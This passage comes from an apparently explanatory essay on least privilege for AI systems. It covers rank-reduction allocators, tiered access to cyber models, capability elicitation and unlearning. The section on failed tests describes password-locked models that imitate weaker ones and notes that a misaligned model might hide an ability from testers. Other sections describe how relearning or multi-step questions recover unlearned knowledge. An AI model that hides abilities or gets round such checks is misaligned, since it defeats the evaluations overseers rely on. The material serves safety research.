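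The monitor's signals about a request $x$, written $s(x)$, could include the user's role or location, although the experiments used only the prompt and the model's response to it. The allocator $\phi$ turns them into a setting, $g(x) = \phi(s(x))$, which the enforcer applies. The aim is to use as little privilege as possible on average while still doing the work well enough:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_x[g(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y}[r(x,y)] \geq u_0$$

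Here $y$ is the model's answer at the chosen setting, $r(x,y)$ is that answer's score from 0 to 1, and $u_0$ is the average score the operator requires.

The enforcer acts on weight matrices, the tables of numbers that a layer uses to combine its inputs. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column by a row. For example,

$$W(2) = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

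The smallest number of patterns that add up to a matrix is its rank, which is 2 here. Setting $g$ to 1 keeps only the larger pattern:

$$W(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second input now has no effect on the layer's outputs, and the first output is always twice the second output. At $g = 0$, every output is zero. A real matrix may have a thousand or more patterns, and $W(g)$ is the sum of the first $g$ of them.

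Cutting patterns from an ordinary trained model ruins its predictions long before the rank gets low, because its training assumed that every pattern would be present. Rauba and colleagues therefore train it further:

1. They split selected matrices into patterns, ordered from largest to smallest.
2. For each batch of text, they pick a random setting $g$ below the maximum.
3. They measure the model's prediction error both at the maximum and at $g$.
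4. They adjust the patterns to reduce both errors.

Including the maximum in every step helps the complete model stay good while the reduced versions improve. The quantity they minimize is

$$e^{-c_{\max}} L(g_{\max}) + c_{\max} + e^{-c_g} L(g) + c_g$$

where $L(g)$ is the prediction error at setting $g$ and $c_g$ is a number that the model learns for that setting. Raising $c_g$ gives the error at $g$ less weight, but it also adds to the total, so training can't simply ignore a setting where the model does badly.

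Rauba and colleagues tested small models on true-or-false puzzles, such as whether every bracket in a string has a partner or whether one string is longer than another. They compared several allocators. Two start each question at the lowest rank and raise it if the model's confidence in its answer is too low, either one step at a time or straight to the maximum. The results below are averages over accuracy targets of 80, 90 and 95 percent.

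| Allocator | Pythia-1B, brackets: accuracy | Average rank | Qwen2.5-0.5B, string lengths: accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 99% | 2,048 | 99% | 896 |
| Always the lowest rank | 87% | 128 | 71% | 56 |
| One rank, chosen on practice questions | 91% | 469 | 92% | 485 |
| Escalation step by step | 90% | 240 | 90% | 223 |
| Escalation straight to the maximum | 90% | 315 | 90% | 385 |

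Step-by-step escalation used about an eighth of the full rank on the bracket puzzle and a quarter on the string puzzle. Accuracy fell by nine percentage points on both, and hard questions needed several passes through the model. At low ranks, the model still did well on the easiest questions and lost the most accuracy on the hardest.

Using a single rank for the entire model can't target one subject, so the researchers also tried cutting the rank of individual matrices. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on about a billion tokens of general text with the method above. Most single cuts had no clear effect, but a few lowered accuracy in particular subjects. Rauba and colleagues then searched for combinations of up to nine cuts that would make the model do badly on a chosen subject and well on the rest. The search heavily penalized any combination that lowered accuracy by more than one percentage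 point in a subject they wanted to keep. It found some combinations that weakened chemistry alone and others that weakened both chemistry and biology, with little loss in other subjects.

The researchers also tested whether a low rank removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of solving the bracket puzzle, then trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the model's internal signals. At ranks of 512 and above, the classifier succeeded even though the model didn't give the answer. At ranks of 64 and below, it did little better than guessing. For this puzzle, cutting the rank removed information about the answer that the instruction alone left in place.

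### What a lower rank rules out

The small matrix above shows why lowering the rank doesn't always make a model safer. Suppose its two inputs record whether a request is about chemistry and whether it looks dangerous, and its outputs are scores for answering and for refusing. A dangerous chemistry question has a 1 for both inputs, so

$$W(2)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W(1)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

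Refusing scores higher than answering at full rank, but reducing the model to rank 1 removes the pattern that responded to danger, so answering then scores higher. A real model has far more patterns, and further training rearranges them, but nothing in the objective preserves the ones that support refusals.

Rauba and colleagues describe lowering $g$ as shrinking the class of functions that the model can compute. That is correct if someone can still choose the weights, since a layer with two patterns can do anything it could do with one by setting the extra pattern to zero. But a deployed model's weights are fixed, so each setting of $g$ produces just one function. Lowering $g$ replaces that function with a different one, which may give a harmful answer where the complete model would have refused.

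Nor does a low rank make any particular text impossible. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, however small. If a harmful answer has probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 63 percent. Rauba and colleagues use this formula to criticize output filters, but it also applies to their own method unless the cut makes the answer so unlikely that nobody could make enough attempts. This may be the case when the answer is a long technical procedure and the cut has removed the model's knowledge of it. They argue in an appendix that repeated queries cannot recover a suppressed ability without escalation, but they concede in their impact statement that carefully adapted prompts or fine-tuning might. The concession is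 easier to defend, since the test with the classifier covered only the bracket puzzle.

The objective also minimizes an average, so it can allow too much ability on a single request. If an operator answers 999 requests at rank 100 and one at rank 2,048, the average is only about 102, yet the one request may be for help with a weapon. An operator could add a ceiling for each request, $g(x) \leq c(x)$, that depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Rauba and colleagues mention such ceilings as a possible use of their system but don't include one in the objective.

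A ceiling on rank would help only if higher ranks were more dangerous, but rank only measures the size of a computation. Rauba and colleagues call it a proxy and say there is no reason to think that a given rank corresponds to a given ability. The plague instructions in their introduction were simple, so a model might produce them at a modest rank, while checking a long proof could require the maximum. The order of difficulty also varies between models. At the lowest rank, Pythia-1B was more accurate at comparing lengths (96 percent) than at matching brackets (87 percent), while Qwen2.5-0.5B was much more accurate at matching brackets (92 percent) than at comparing lengths (71 percent).

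Setting a separate rank for each matrix fits abilities more closely, but it brings back the problem Xu found in permission tables. If one setting cuts a matrix in an early layer and another cuts one in a late layer, neither setting is smaller than the other. Rauba and colleagues found many arrangements of cuts that suppressed the same subject, and used test scores to choose among them. Those scores covered only a few academic subjects, so two arrangements with similar scores could leave a model with very different abilities outside those subjects.

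### Escalation

Escalation is the part of this proposal that most resembles sudo. Both start low and grant extra privilege briefly, but sudo responds to a person's command and checks whether that person may give it. In the puzzle experiments, the only trigger was the model's uncertainty,

$$1 - \max_i p(y_i \mid x)$$

where $p(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. When this number is above a threshold, the rank goes up and nobody has to approve it.

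Anyone can therefore get more ability by asking a harder question. Many dangerous requests are hard, so this kind of allocator might give the most ability to people who should have the least. It can also fail to help someone with a legitimate request, because a model at low rank may be confident in a wrong answer and so never escalate to a higher rank.

Yudkowsky's minimality principle leads to stricter conditions for searches across every field of knowledge. LessWrong's entry describes a design in which most routine operations would search within one field. Searches across all fields would be rarer and visible to the programmers. Each would need explicit permission, and operators would have to validate the results before the AI continued.

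| | What prompts the increase | Who or what approves it | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sudo | An administrator's command | A list of allowed users and commands, usually with a password | None |
| Escalation in the tests by Rauba and colleagues | Low confidence in an answer | An automatic threshold | Another confidence test, unless the rank is at its maximum |
| Search across all fields, as LessWrong describes it | A goal that seems to need many fields | Explicit permission | Operators validate it before the AI continues |

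Checking the result matters because a request that looks harmless may produce a dangerous strategy, which operators could reject before the AI acted on it. But reviewers may not understand all the fields in a strategy that combines ten. Keeping such searches rare would at least give them time, and might keep them from approving strategies automatically, as people may do when coding agents ask for permission every few minutes.

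It is less clear how a program would detect that a search had crossed from one field into another. A programmer can put a check in front of a chess program's search because the search is a separate routine, but a language model has no such routine. Its answer about preventing an epidemic may draw on biology, statistics and law in one sentence, without any request that a check could block.

When a model has removable modules, software outside the model loads them, and that software is one place to put a check. An operator could require approval before anyone runs the virology and cybersecurity modules together. This would be a limited version of Yudkowsky's rule, because the check would apply to the knowledge available to the model, whether or not the model used it in a search.

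### Access for different users

An allocator may find it hard to judge some questions that a model can easily answer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. If the model has only the text, it has to refuse both or answer both. An attacker can also split an obviously harmful request into several ordinary-looking questions like this one.

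Wybitul proposes refusing these ambiguous requests by default and answering them for verified users. Experts would divide a field into categories by risk and choose a form of verification for each. Basic biology would remain open to everyone. Gene-editing protocols might require proof of identity, which costs under two dollars per user, and questions about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. The system would check whether the user's credentials cover the category of each output. In doubtful cases, it could log the answer and review it further before showing it to the user.

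Offering verification for requests that a model would otherwise refuse could only help legitimate users, who could still choose to accept the refusal. Requiring it for questions that models now answer would inconvenience people, but Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. The burden would be uneven, since researchers in countries without a recognized certificate could lose access. Linking real names to questions also creates a risk of surveillance.

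The category of a request still has to be detected, and Wybitul considers doing this with separate models for each level of access, outside classifiers, or expert modules inside one model. With modules, the system would check the user's credentials when, for example, the virology module activated. An attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose the knowledge stored in it. Wybitul hadn't tested this design in 2025. The GRAM experiments a year later showed that small models can keep such knowledge in modules, but those modules don't activate automatically when a question requires them.

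Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats limiting access as a main defense against misuse, for example by restricting dangerous abilities to vetted groups of users and approved purposes. It describes suppressing an ability within the model as technically hard to achieve. The plan also includes protecting the weights from theft, because a thief could remove many safeguards by fine-tuning.

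By late 2026, leading companies were controlling access to cybersecurity help in tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, describes three levels of access for professionals:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
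|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of power grids and other critical systems | Organizations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

The page advises customers to treat each level like other privileged access, give it only to the groups that need it, and give most employees none. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities are forbidden at every level. A security firm also needs separate approval to use its access for clients. In one arrangement, the firm's staff use the model and review the finished work, and the client never prompts the model. This addresses a version of the confused deputy problem, in which an unapproved client uses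 the firm's access by sending the model instructions.

OpenAI's Daybreak program shows how much these tiers depend on refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. Daybreak Blue gives them the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the outside filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training in security work and fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits, with the filters and 2.0 percent without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent.

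Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits, but the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did best on a harder test of attacking part of the Chrome browser when both were limited to the standard 300 turns. The general model evidently had much of the skill that the higher tier offers. For advanced requests, the main difference between tiers was whether the model would use that skill.

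Companies have continued to restrict newer models in this way. In November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber would go first to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, so the limit depends partly on the model's own behavior. In biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* reports that the company extended access to the model GPT-Rosalind in May to vetted developers and US government partners.

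These programs are closer to standing access than to least privilege for each task. A penetration tester with Red Team access keeps it even while writing a report that needs no exploits. Requiring a new approval before every task would restrict access more, but Anthropic's reviews for that tier have a two-week target and were running late because of high demand. Companies can combine standing access with narrower controls on actions. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to have software review any action that needs elevated permissions before an agent carries it out, and to specify which systems the agent may access.

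### Jobs that reveal their needs along the way

An agent often doesn't know at the start of a job what it will need, so a common approach is to begin with few permissions and request more as needed. Xu tested whether this leaves an agent with more permissions than the job requires. In 23,448 simulated workflows on Google's services, each with two to eight operations, a program took the narrowest sufficient grant at every step. It finished with a grant that was minimal for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5 percent of them. Even a program that took the widest minimal grant at each step ended up with excess permissions in 5.5 percent of workflows.

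That is encouraging for permissions, but in Xu's program each operation was known when the program reached it. Real agents choose their own steps, and two agents may solve the same problem by different routes that need different permissions. Xu cites a 2003 analysis by Fred Schneider, which argues that no general method can compute the least privilege a program needs.

Abilities are harder to add in this way. An agent without permission to read a file gets an error message and can ask for access, but a model without an ability usually gets no such message. Suppose a model with its cybersecurity module off is repairing a program that crashes because of an attack. It may not recognize the signs of an attack, and so spend hours rewriting working code without ever asking for the module that would help. The person supervising it may not recognize the signs either.

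An operator could start with a low level of ability and raise it until the work succeeds. In the puzzle experiments, Rauba and colleagues chose ranks and confidence thresholds using questions with known answers. A company that handles thousands of similar support requests could do something similar. This works when failures do little harm and are easy to notice, but a research project may have no known answers to check against, and its mistakes may stay hidden for months.

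The minimality principle applies least privilege to a job that nobody has done before. Operators can't try a pivotal act at several levels of ability to find the lowest one that works, and a failed attempt might not leave time for another. They would have to estimate the level from smaller tasks and their own judgment. Operators who feared failure would add extra ability as a safety margin, but according to Yudkowsky, any increase in the AI's power increases the danger.

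## Checking that a withheld ability is absent

An operator who withholds an ability from a model needs a way to confirm that the model lacks it. In ordinary computer security, a main purpose of least privilege was to make such checks manageable. Auditors of the Multics operating system had to check each possible connection between two programs as a potential defect, so Saltzer wanted to make unnecessary connections impossible, even if no program was using them.

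### Inside and outside ring zero

Multics arranged its programs in rings. Programs in ring zero, at the center, had the powers of the system's supervisor, and programs further out had fewer. Ring zero contained the traffic controller, which shared the processor among the programs waiting to run, and a record called the Active Process Table. If another program wrote to that table by mistake, the traffic controller could fail even though its own code was correct.

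The command processor, which handles the commands users type, didn't need supervisor powers, so the designers put it outside ring zero. The rings kept it from writing to the table, so an auditor certifying the traffic controller didn't have to inspect the command processor. The same was true of the message facility in ring one.

The auditor had much more to read inside ring zero. A program in PL/I, the language Saltzer discusses, can normally reach only the variables it declares, but a program that uses pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) can reach any data in the ring. The auditor therefore had to inspect every ring-zero program that used pointers and verify that it couldn't affect the table. Saltzer concluded that using pointers unnecessarily violates least privilege.

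A neural network is more like the inside of ring zero. In a typical language model, each layer adds its results to a list of numbers that all later layers read, so almost any weight can influence almost any answer. An auditor can read a program with pointers and work out what it does, but nobody can tell which abilities depend on a weight by looking at it. A removable module, such as those in GRAM, is more like the command processor, because it can't affect anything once it is deleted. The auditor still has to check whether the rest of the model learned the same material.

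### What a failed test shows

An auditor can look up a permission in a table, but testers have to check for an ability by giving the model a task and seeing how well it does. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, because the test may not have brought it out.

Elicitation is everything testers do to narrow that gap, from improving prompts to fine-tuning. To study how well it works, researchers have built models with known hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A tester without the password would underestimate them. *The Elicitation Game* compared elicitation methods on models of this kind, including a new type that was harder to unlock. On a programming task, only fine-tuning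 brought out the new type's hidden ability. A misaligned model might also hide an ability, and testers would have no password to check whether they had missed it.

Fine-tuning makes the result harder to interpret, because it can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already knew. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical at the start, and both can improve with training. They propose measuring how much information the model takes in along the way:

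$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L$ is the finished model's average error on new examples. Both are in bits, so the error is 1 bit when the model gives the right answer a probability of one half, and 2 bits when the probability is one quarter.

Suppose two models start with an error of 1 bit on yes-or-no questions, which is the same as guessing at random. After one training example, the first model's error drops to 0.1 bits and stays there. It has absorbed 0.9 bits, far too little to have learned a subject, so it probably had the ability already. The second model's error falls steadily to 0.1 bits over a thousand examples, so it has absorbed about 450 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the second probably got most of its ability from the training.

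Surprisingly little can be enough to bring out an ability that a real model already has. *Bits That Count* found that a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large part of a model's best performance, and that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between a model before fine-tuning and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95 percent of it.

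These results are upper bounds on how much effort it takes to bring out an ability. If someone succeeds by training 100 weights, 100 are enough, and a better method might need fewer. To certify that an ability is absent, an auditor would need a lower bound, showing that no method could succeed with little effort. A high EDL doesn't provide one, because its value depends on the training procedure, and another procedure might reach the same performance with less information.

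### Revoking an ability

Unlearning is the closest counterpart to revoking a permission. An administrator who deletes a line from an access list can confirm the change by rereading the list. Developers usually check unlearning by asking the model questions, which doesn't show whether the ability was removed or only hidden.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an exact definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the answer if

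$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate how much information a large model retains after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, applied unlearning to all of them, and then retrained the model on four-fifths of them. If the model also improved on the remaining fifth, it must have still had those facts after unlearning.

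On a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, retraining restored at least 88 percent of the original accuracy for every unlearning method tested. This result applies to facts the model had learned in its main training, and to unlearning that lowered its other scores by no more than 5 percent. Most of the knowledge had survived, although the 88 percent figure overstates how much because it includes lucky guesses. On four-option questions, for example, a model whose accuracy falls from 60 to 53 percent keeps 88 percent of its accuracy but only 80 percent of its advantage over guessing. Harsher unlearning did much more damage to the model's other knowledge and still often failed to prevent the recovery.

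The result was different for the birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, less than 35 percent of the accuracy returned. Experiments that add knowledge to a finished model and then remove it may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from the main training.

Two years later, a standard method still did badly on the same type of test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions where guessing would score about 25 percent. The first method in the table, representation misdirection, scrambles a model's internal signals for the unwanted subject.

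| Subject and method | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | General knowledge after unlearning (65.1% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, representation misdirection | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Biology, representation misdirection | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| Cybersecurity, most resistant combination of methods | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

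Xiao and colleagues explain the recovery by looking at how a model's internal signals vary. Most of the variation is along a few directions, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes the signals along those. Their analysis predicts that after $t$ steps of retraining, the share of the change that has been reversed along direction $k$ is about

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 t}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount of variation along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 95 percent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variation. They therefore designed a method that aims unlearning at the directions with little variation.

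By itself, their method lowered the accuracy after retraining only slightly, from 55.8 to 52.0 percent for one type of unlearning. An earlier technique, which removes the high-variation directions from each weight update, lowered it to 37.2 percent, and the two together lowered it to the 31.6 percent in the table. That is close to guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge, but the result covers only one type of attack.

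Low recovery after retraining can also mean that unlearning has ruined the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions that had kept their general abilities regained 27 and 30 percentage points on the removed subjects. Some others regained little, but only because their general behavior had collapsed before retraining.

Sometimes a different question can recover knowledge that a model appears to have lost. A model that no longer names a company's founder when asked directly may still use the name to answer where the founder was born. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five unlearning methods, removed knowledge was easier to recover with questions that required several steps of reasoning than with direct questions in most of the models tested. The methods seem to block the usual route to a fact but leave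 most of the related knowledge intact.

Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, has worked better. The new model starts with random weights, so it has no hidden knowledge and can learn only what the outputs reveal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to suppress Korean in models of 100 million weights that had learned both English and Korean, and to suppress multiplication and division in models that had learned arithmetic. They then distilled each result into a new model. The new models picked up the missing skill much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning. In some cases, they were about as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

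Training a new model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. They mixed its weights with random numbers $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$\beta$ sets the size of the noise. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of what remains hidden in the model, but the repair takes longer. At the method's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. The method also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

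The advantage was smaller on an existing model with two billion weights. The removal of weapons-related knowledge became more robust, but the model's score on general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88 percent, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, about 0.015 percent of the amount used in its original training.

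### Why finding the knowledge has not been enough

If developers knew which weights held a fact, they could presumably change only those weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports this idea. It identified groups of weights that encode particular concepts in two open models and found that ordinary unlearning barely changed them. Directly ablating these weights removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks.

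But nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so it is hard to tell whether a method failed because it targeted the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the place themselves. They taught two models facts about invented authors while letting only a random 10 percent of certain weights change. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those weights or a different 10 percent.

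Knowing which weights held the facts made no detectable difference. For both models and all four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting the chosen facts and keeping others was about the same whichever region the researchers changed, with every p-value above 0.3. In a further test, they tried to make each layer's output match that of a model that had never learned the facts. Changing the wrong weights worked about as well as changing the right ones. One part of a network can apparently learn to cancel what another part contributes, so the model stops giving the answer even though the original weights still hold it.

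That experiment measured what the models answered after unlearning, not whether the facts could be brought back. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tried to bring facts back in *LACUNA*, and found that it mattered which weights the unlearning changed. They inserted personal details of invented people into chosen weights in models with one billion and seven billion weights. They then scored how well each unlearning method targeted those weights, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the main test, on email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, even though it was very good at stopping the model from giving out the addresses. A simple method that was given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915.

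The researchers then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked repeatedly for the removed ones. The method that was given the location leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone numbers and driver's license numbers it did no better than the best ordinary method. Knowing the location may therefore help some removals last, even if it doesn't improve the answers immediately after unlearning. Both experiments added facts to a finished model, and Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest that such facts can be easier to remove than facts learned in the main training.

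Further training can also change which parts of a model matter for a task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes while fine-tuning two models, with seven and eight billion weights, on various tasks. The important parts shifted considerably, even for a task the model had already mastered. They shifted most in attention layers, which carry information between words and which earlier research associates with skills, and less in the layers associated with factual knowledge. An auditor's record of which parts of a model support a skill may therefore be out of date after the next update, and would need checking more often than a similar record for facts.

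GRAM avoids the search by choosing the location before the main training starts. Boglioni and colleagues similarly recommend confining sensitive data to particular weights or modules from the beginning, because an ordinary model may not store it in any one place.

### What would count as a certificate

The most informative check compares the model with one of the same design that has never trained on the unwanted material. Comparing only their answers isn't enough. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model that knew Korean to imitate one that had never seen it, until the two models' outputs were almost identical on both English and Korean text. They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The imitator learned it much faster, so it had kept something from its earlier training that its answers didn't show.

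A better test would compare how quickly the unlearned model and a model never taught the material can learn it. If the unlearned model learns no faster under many different attacks, unlearning has probably worked about as well as never teaching the material. Several attacks are necessary because developers can make a model resist one kind of fine-tuning without removing the ability. Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of training settings on a model built to resist fine-tuning, and recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model.

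No list of attacks is complete. Deeb and Roger note that if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. They built a model that hid some birthdays while still giving similar ones, which lowered its accuracy on the hidden ones from 98 to 35 percent. Retraining raised it to 83 percent, but a model might hide things in ways that nobody has thought to test. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that existing verification methods can give only probabilistic guarantees, whereas laws on deleting personal data assume that the data is either gone or not.

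The comparison model may have the ability too. The chess models trained without checks had still learned most of what makes a good reply to a check, so matching one of them would not show that the skill was absent. Barez and colleagues warn that a model could reconstruct a removed ability, such as planning a chemical synthesis, from harmless knowledge it still has.

Cost also limits the comparison. To make it for a frontier model, the developer would have to repeat the main training on filtered data, and could then release the filtered model instead. In practice, developers would have to test an unlearning method on small models and assume it works equally well on large ones.

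These checks are harder for skills than for facts. Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that don't help a model work out the others. They say it can't be applied to a skill such as programming, because practice on some programming problems helps with the rest. For planning, even the comparison model would be hard to build, because plans appear in so many kinds of text that a model trained without that text would lack much more than planning.

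## Need-to-know rules for a system that can infer

Even if developers remove a subject from a model perfectly, the model may be able to work it out from everything else it knows. Governments have long had the same problem with people, and they usually respond by telling people only what their task requires, the need-to-know rule that Saltzer and Schroeder cited. Keeping someone ignorant of a fact is harder than refusing requests to read a file, because people can learn the fact without opening the file.

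### Clearances and compartments

Military files carry a level such as Secret or Top Secret, and a clearance sets the highest level its holder may read. The clearance reflects how much a government trusts someone, but doesn't depend on what they are working on. Need-to-know adds a second test. Governments divide sensitive work into compartments, and an officer with a Top Secret clearance is not allowed to read even a Secret file about submarines without admission to the submarine compartment.

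In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned these rules into a mathematical model for computers. A person with level $L$ and a set of compartments $C$ may read a file with level $l$ and compartments $c$ only if

$$L \geq l \quad \text{and} \quad c \subseteq C$$

Another rule stops programs from writing to files at a lower level. Without it, a program could read a Top Secret report and copy it into a file that anyone can open. These rules limit reading and writing, but not what a reader can conclude from permitted files.

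The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, divided information into compartments on a huge scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote in his memoir that each person should know everything the job required and nothing else. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, the chemist William Wilcox could refer to uranium only as "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, as the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)* records.

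Groves thought compartmentalization also made people concentrate on their own work, but many scientists disliked it. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on weekly scientific meetings there because he thought hard problems required an exchange of ideas. The meetings were an exception for senior scientists, and the exception applied only within the laboratory.

### Facts that nobody was allowed to read

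Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned that a system might release statistics about a group while protecting each person's record, and that users might then be able to work out the records. They left the problem out of their 1975 paper, but it is easy to demonstrate. Suppose ten people work in an office and the payroll system reveals only averages. The average salary is 50,000 for all ten people and 48,000 for nine of them. Anyone who asks for both averages can calculate the tenth salary:

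$$10 \times 50{,}000 - 9 \times 48{,}000 = 68{,}000$$

The guard was right to allow each request, and nobody read the tenth person's record. Database researchers call this the inference problem.

An obvious defense is to refuse questions about very small groups. The system must also refuse questions about nearly everyone, since subtracting the answer from the company's total would reveal the few people left out. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that a user can often get around both restrictions. Suppose a company has 100 employees, one of whom is a lawyer, and its system gives total salaries only for groups of 10 to 90. A snooper who wants the lawyer's salary asks for four totals:

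| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lives north of the river | 40 | 2,000,000 |
| Lives south of the river | 60 | 3,100,000 |
| Lives north of the river or is a lawyer | 41 | 2,068,000 |
| Lives south of the river or is a lawyer | 60 | 3,100,000 |

Adding the last two totals and subtracting the first two gives the lawyer's salary, 68,000, because everyone else's salary cancels out while the lawyer's is added twice and subtracted once. The snooper doesn't need to know where the lawyer lives.

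The company could log every question and refuse any that would complete such a calculation. But two employees could each ask half the questions, and someone may already know a few salaries from conversation. The system could instead add small random errors to its answers, but this would make the answers less useful to honest users.

Aggregation is a related problem, in which harmless items become sensitive when someone collects them. An intelligence agency may not mind if one employee's telephone number gets out, but its complete directory would reveal how many people it employs and how it organizes them.

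Groves worried about both problems. Isegoria's blog post *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* quotes him calling such piecing together a main source of knowledge for every intelligence organization. The government therefore asked newspapers and radio stations to avoid terms such as "atomic energy". Since the list of terms was itself a clue, it included decoys such as "yttrium". A lack of information can be a clue too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

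### Metering what an AI learns

An AI can get information from its training, from the prompts and files that people give it, and from its own searches. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed controlling this information from the start. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on molecular nanotechnology, was writing about a future in which AI can rapidly improve AI and nobody understands what the resulting systems contain. He expected that people would use such systems anyway. His proposal has four main steps:

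1. An AI rewrites an AI to make it as small as possible, on the condition that the result can still learn whatever its developers teach it.
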